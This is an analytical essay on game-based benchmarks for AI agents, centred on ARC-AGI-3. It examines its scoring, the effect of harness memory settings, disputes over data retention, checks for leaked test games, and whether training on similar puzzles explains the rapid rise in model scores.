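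In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should focus on an agent's ability to work out a game's rules. They use "world model" to mean an agent's internal picture of its surroundings, including what objects are there, how they behave and what causes what. They believe that people adapt quickly because they can build such a picture from very little experience. In their view, most tests miss this ability because they measure either what a system learned from a huge dataset or how well it plays after long training.

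They describe the process with Bayes' rule, where Ω is a possible world model and e is what the agent has observed:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω) × P(Ω)

Suppose a player meets a red tile in a new game. Experience of other games suggests an 80% chance that red tiles are harmful. The player steps on it and nothing happens. If harmful tiles fail to hurt 10% of the time and safe ones never hurt, the chance that red tiles are harmful falls to

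(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%

The player has learned a lot from one step, whereas walking across an empty room would have left the estimate at 80%. A good player looks for experiments that are as informative as this step.

The starting estimate comes from more general knowledge. They say that what a player learns on one level of *Super Mario* helps on the next, and that mastering one platform game makes another easier to learn. They don't object to an agent starting with broad experience, but it also has to notice when that experience misleads it, as people do in games that break the laws of physics.

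They define a novel game as one whose rules, mechanics, object properties or goals are hidden at first or change during play. New levels of a known game don't qualify. They also think that games written in description languages are often too simple for testing large language models. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to their proposal because it gives the agent no instructions. Chollet co-wrote both papers.

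The final score in such a test would not show how quickly an agent learned the rules. An agent that finishes a level in 200 moves may have understood it after 20 and then played slowly, or may have stumbled on the exit at the end. A tester could distinguish these cases by stopping the game now and then and asking the agent what the next move will do. Asking people the same questions would show whether they or the agent learned the rules faster.

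This proposal conflicts to some extent with AI GameStore, although several researchers worked on both. Copies of bestselling games represent what people play, while games with hidden and changing rules are better at forcing an agent to learn. The choice is much like the one between Chollet's artificial tasks and the hundred-game challenge. Evaluators need both kinds of game if they want to make claims about how an agent handles the games people play and how well it learns.

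### Checking a private test and paying for it

Faults are harder to find in private games. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games in gg-bench by hand and found that all ten followed their rulebooks. With a sample that small, up to about a quarter of the games could still be faulty. Anyone can check the other 116 because gg-bench is public, but only AI GameStore's own researchers can check its private games.

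ARC Prize tries to make up for this by publishing its testing software and recordings of models playing. A panel of three outside academics reviews its methods, though not every result. Its staff and board members stay out of decisions about any AI company in which they have a personal interest.

Another useful check is a second private test by a different author. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games, about four times as much as GPT-5.6 had two weeks earlier. But The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without access to the test games. Neither result proves that it did, but a second test in an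 unfamiliar format is harder for a developer to prepare for.

Comparing agents with humans adds to the cost because every new game needs new players. This is manageable for AI GameStore, where scored human play totaled about 35 hours. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid $115 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. One session per person would have cost about $57,500 before bonuses.

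Testing the models can cost even more. GPT-6 Astra's 12 published runs on the semi-private games cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each and about $359,000 in total. The runs covered six levels of reasoning and two harnesses, and each exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. At these prices, few outsiders could repeat the tests even if they had the games.

### Private games on a company's servers

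Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers or those of cloud companies, so a tester can't download one and run it in private. At every turn, the harness sends the current state of the game to those servers and receives a move, so they handle everything the model sees and every move it makes. AI GameStore's private games are therefore semi-private in practice, and Claude also wrote their code.

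Testers can avoid this with open models. TCG-Bench accepts links to downloadable models, which its researchers can run themselves. ARC Prize keeps a more restricted set of tasks for its competition, where entrants submit programs.

ARC Prize requires every company to agree not to retain data from its semi-private sets. It also turns off web search, since a model's search queries could reveal the tasks. It still expects some leakage over time and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

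ARC Prize also looks for leaks of its semi-private tasks by comparing models' scores on them with their scores on the public tasks. A leak should narrow the gap in ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and widen it in ARC-AGI-3, where the public games are harder. The check becomes much less useful once a model scores almost 100% on both sets.

The rule against retention led to a dispute in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that from 9 June, the company would keep customers' prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. The policy applied on every platform, and customers could not opt out through the zero-retention arrangements available for older models. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety work and would not train new models on it.

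ARC Prize declined to run its private tests on Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

Keeping data for 30 days is different from training on it, and Anthropic's promise would have ruled out the most obvious harm. But ARC Prize could not have checked whether Anthropic kept that promise, and leaked games cannot be made secret again. An exception for one company would also have made it harder to refuse others. But refusing meant that the public had no ARC Prize score for a leading model when it came out.

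ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. In November 2026, its *Results* page listed the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry is dated 9 June, but the scores must be later, because ARC Prize had refused to run the tests then. The page gives no reason for the reversal, and ARC Prize's policy still requires companies not to retain the data.

The page lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. The retention terms may not be the reason, because several models from other companies also lack one. Fable 5.2 was the first Fable model with a published ARC-AGI-3 score, 97.72%, which came out five months after the dispute began.

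## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9% on unpublished games

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, none of the four leading models it tested scored more than 0.5% on the unpublished games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Part of the rise came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. The rest could mean that models had become much better at unfamiliar games, or that they had become familiar with games of this kind.

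### Games without instructions

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and, in some games, the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt contains an instruction to win the game, but no explanation of what winning involves or what the keys do.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on the kind of early knowledge Chollet listed for the first ARC benchmark. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine rules the player has had to discover.

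The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical check, they compared the programs needed to solve two games. The games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined. For example, if the separate programs take 300 and 500 lines, the single program would have to take 400 lines or fewer.

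Giving a game new colours or a new layout wouldn't make it pass as a different game under this check, because the solving program would stay much the same. But the result depends on how well someone wrote the programs, since there might be a shorter combined version that nobody thought of. The check is also impractical for comparing a new game with the thousands of existing ones, because someone would have to write a program for each.

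Ten members of the public tried each candidate game. ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The finished benchmark has 135 games in three sets.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
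| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing companies' models through their servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Judging programs entered in the prize competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, and developers could train on the public ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one. The designers also made the hidden games unlike the public ones, with few rules in common, so that generating thousands of variations on the public games would not cover the test.

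### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human figure:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio keeps agents from earning much credit by trying everything until something works.

The count includes the first moves an agent makes in a game, so exploring lowers its score. Between moves, an agent can reason for as long as it likes, or write a program that simulates the game and search for a solution inside it, without losing points. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests agents on games that are new to them and measures their practice in moves, which suits agents that compute a lot before each one.

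For the human figure, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level and takes one from the middle, such as the third best of five. This is a demanding standard because it excludes people who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that matched the human figure on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. An agent can earn up to 115% on a level by beating the human figure, which can make up for slower play on other levels, but its score for each game is capped at 100%. The final score is the average over all the games.

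Under these weights, the first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the game's total score, or about 4.8%. A model that completed only the introductory level of every such game, at the human pace, would have scored almost ten times as much as the best model did in March.

### Perfect scores on the public games

ARC Prize's rules against task-specific and domain-specific overfitting apply to the harness as well as the model. An agent's score on a public game doesn't count if its developers used knowledge of that game to write the harness. A harness with strategies for this kind of game also breaks the rules.

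ARC Prize never ranks systems on the public games, because it can't make sure that developers haven't used them. To show how little a public score proves, it released a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on all 25 public games. The Brute used the same trick in Atari, and it works in both cases because the games contain no randomness.

Before the release, the designers also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University let a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

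*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. TR87 is an odd example of this, because it was not among the three games the researchers worked with. The harness evidently carried over to one new game but not to another. The result better supports the paper's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could already read the grid and operate the controls. In TR87 it had lacked a good way to use what it saw.

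By July, outside developers were reporting almost perfect scores on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced a harness called Schema, which has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan its moves inside the program. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98%. The best verified score they cited for the hidden games at the time was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

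Those two numbers come from different models, harnesses and games. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol alone make it easier to see what mattered.

| Harness | Games | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Public | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with two settings changed | Public | 38.3% |
| Schema | Public | 95.35% |

With the standard harness, the model scored 5.5 points lower on the hidden games than on the public ones. Switching from the standard harness to Schema raised its score on the public games by 82 points. Most of the gap in July was therefore due to the harness, but the table can't show how well Schema would have done on hidden games. Schema's developers could study the public games while they built it. They also reran any game on which it scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the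 better score, which raised the average somewhat.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent that could keep files and run Python. The most elaborate version had to write a program that reproduced everything it had observed in the game, while the simplest only had to keep a description in words. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, even the simplest version completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

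In the main part of the study, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using a better model or more reasoning often made more difference than switching between the four versions. Each combination played each game only once, so small differences between versions mean little. Rodionov cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games and that nobody had tested the agents on hidden games. A model that had trained on the public games would probably finish them quickly.

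In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), exposure to the test games was intentional. An agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 public levels and wrote manuals about the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using the manuals. This is useful evidence that one model can teach another, but it doesn't measure how well Gemini would explore a new game.

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. This score was presumably also on the public games, since the first reported 100% on the hidden games came later.

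### Two settings that OpenAI changed

OpenAI had expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do better than 7.8%. In late July, it published an explanation based on the model's logs. After each move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and the brief notes with each one. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. So the model had to work out the game again at every move, and in long games it also lost its early discoveries.

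OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning available for later moves. The other, compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, the model then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

This was a fair test of the harness because the model and the games stayed the same. Neither setting contained information about ARC-AGI-3, and both would help in almost any long task where a model has to remember what it did an hour ago.

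ARC Prize first defended its approach, saying that official scores use one standard method, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. A common interface makes it harder for a company to slip help for the benchmark into its own software, but it also favours models that write good notes over models that depend on private reasoning. The technology site Noqta argued that using the two settings was closer to correcting a mistake in how the model ran than to tuning it for the test, because any developer could switch them on.

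Since 3 September, when it published the results for GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has reported two kinds of score. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, including preserved reasoning and compaction. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

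This departed from the April paper, which had said that official scores would use no harness. But the paper had also predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside companies' products, just as prompting models to reason step by step had led to models that do so on their own. A company's standard memory features fit that description. The official ranking still excludes harnesses with advice about ARC-AGI-3, which are too specific to fit it.

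According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Alexis Fox, lead author of the Duke harness, and colleagues won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper contest for an approach that gives a model its complete history and lets it search the record with code. Meanwhile, OpenAI added an experimental feature to its coding product that lets Astra search earlier parts of a long session.

### From GPT-6 Astra to the current ranking

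ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort. The costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
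| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The 99.9% is the best of several runs, but the others scored almost as high. With the standard harness, more reasoning made a run cheaper because the model needed fewer moves to finish. The adapter removed most of the difference between reasoning effort levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

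Preserved reasoning can't fully explain that last result, because a model with reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Keeping a fuller record of the game may have mattered more. The model may also have done some of its reasoning in its visible replies.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW points out that on the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. A change of harness can't explain that eightfold increase in about two months.

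These are the main semi-private results up to early December 2026.

| Model | Score reported in | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
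| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |

The December scores come from Faisal, except for Fable 5.2's 97.7%. Fable 5.2 presumably got that score with the adapter, since it scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

The order of the models depends on the harness. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. When each model uses its own company's memory features through an adapter, Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by two points and is level with Gemini 4 Argon. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the leading models, and the differences in the standard scores partly reflect how well the models take notes.

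### Leaked games

ARC Prize has to trust companies not to keep the semi-private games it sends them, as the dispute with Anthropic over data retention showed. One of its checks for leaks is to compare scores on public and hidden games, but it has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult than the public ones. By November, the testing policy described the public games as harder and expected models to score higher on the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, which fits the paper's account. Without knowing which account is right, an outsider can't tell whether a leak would narrow or widen the gap between the scores.

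The prize competition is better evidence. Entrants submit programs that run without internet access, and ARC Prize judges them on the fully private games, which it doesn't send to AI companies. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. A leak from a company's servers can't explain that score. The result shows that a system can do well on hidden games without a leak, even on limited hardware, though it doesn't prove that no semi-private game leaked.

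Entrants have also made rapid progress. Tufa Labs also won a preview competition in August 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. That program was a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and used this to guide its search. The two contests used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the earlier program was far from able to work out rules and plan ahead.

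Replays could provide a further check on leaks. ARC Prize records the fewest actions needed to finish a level once a player understands it, and how many actions people took on their first attempt. The difference is roughly the number of actions used to explore. An agent that had memorised a leaked game could skip exploring and solve each level directly. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Either a leak or careful exploration followed by nearly perfect planning could produce that result, and someone would have to look at the opening moves of each game to tell the two apart.

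### Training on lookalikes

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have prepared a model for the earlier ARC benchmarks.

1. Ask a model to invent new tasks in the benchmark's style.
2. Have it solve them, and use a program to check the answers.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat with the improved model, for up to millions of tasks.

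The resulting model would not have seen any of the test tasks, but it would have trained on many similar ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Part of its evidence is that Gemini 3 had learned the ARC colour code.

The same method would work for ARC-AGI-3. A program can check solutions automatically because the game shows when the player has won. The game engine is public and fast, and the 25 public games show the format. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing those games, which developers can download. Any company that released a model in September had about five months beforehand to use all this.

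Lookalikes may not explain the whole rise. ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 when the benchmark came out, so its developers could hardly have trained it on copies of most of the public games. It still reached 97.1% on the TR87 variant once it could search its own history. Some of the ability later models showed therefore existed before the benchmark was public but didn't show under the standard harness. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on BP35, which suggests that later models also needed something more.

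The design of the hidden games is another reason. If their rules overlap as little with the public ones as ARC Prize intended, practice on copies of the public games would not have taught a model the hidden games' rules, but it could have taught the model to try each key once, look for a counter, check which colours block movement, and expect the next level to add a rule. Such a model would resemble the genre player described earlier, which practised on forty platform games before the test. Its score would show real skill at new games in a familiar format.

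ARC Prize saw Astra write down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invent a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is direct evidence that the model was working things out during the test. It doesn't rule out training on similar games, since practice on thousands of small puzzle games would be a good way to teach that habit. The 96.7% score without reasoning is also ambiguous, because the model may have trained on many similar games or may be strong enough that these games are easy for it.

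Testing an older model with the adapter could help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. If its training ended before the benchmark's release and it did much better with the adapter, lookalikes could not be the reason. If it stayed near zero, the improvement would have to come from later training, though not necessarily from training on lookalikes. Testing a new model on private games in another format, as Guanghan Ning did with Witness, would show how far its skill extends.

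ARC-AGI-3 is limited in what it measures. ARC Prize notes that its games have a fixed format, no chance events and definite goals, and says that Astra's results do not amount to artificial general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

On present evidence, the rise probably has several causes. Better memory accounts for a large and measurable part of it, and the models themselves also improved a great deal, since their standard scores rose too. Familiarity with the format probably contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. There is less evidence for leakage than for any of these other explanations.

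### What developers disclosed

OpenAI was more open about training data for an earlier ARC result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI staff added that this was a tiny fraction of the model's training data. Using the set was legitimate because ARC Prize had published it for training. But ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 trained without that data, so readers couldn't tell how much the data had helped.

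ARC-AGI-3 has no training set, which makes disclosure more important. In a footnote to the Astra announcement, OpenAI states that its harness changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This answers the objection about the harness but leaves open whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, which OpenAI could have clarified in one more sentence.

One ARC Prize rule is meant to discourage such training without requiring anyone to disclose it. To qualify for the verified ranking, a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons in its testing policy that a company with that many paying customers needs its models to be good at more than one benchmark. The rule should keep out a model built only for ARC puzzles, but it offers little protection against a general model whose training data includes a small share of similar puzzles, because customers would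 never notice.

It can be hard to draw the line even when a developer describes the training. For example, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) presents a prize competition entry that scored 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, the provisional ranking shown during a contest. The entry uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours.

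During play, the agent learns only through its context and its own files. It tests ideas about a game's rules with short sequences of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed or ruled out and any scripts it can reuse. Frieder did not train the network's weights (its adjustable values) on the test games, so by that standard each game is new to the agent.

But one of the selected submissions switches after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. The system also records its agents' sessions in a form suited to such training. If those sessions came from ARC-style games, the model had practised the benchmark's format without seeing the test, which is domain-specific overfitting under ARC Prize's definition. The competition allows this, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels Kaggle entries as purpose-built.

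The harness is just as hard to classify. Its instructions to write down confirmed rules and test ideas a few moves at a time are good advice for almost any unfamiliar game. But Frieder chose them for an agent that had to play ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's rules count benchmark-specific strategies as special preparation. The same instructions would be an ordinary part of a general-purpose agent whose developer had never heard of the test.
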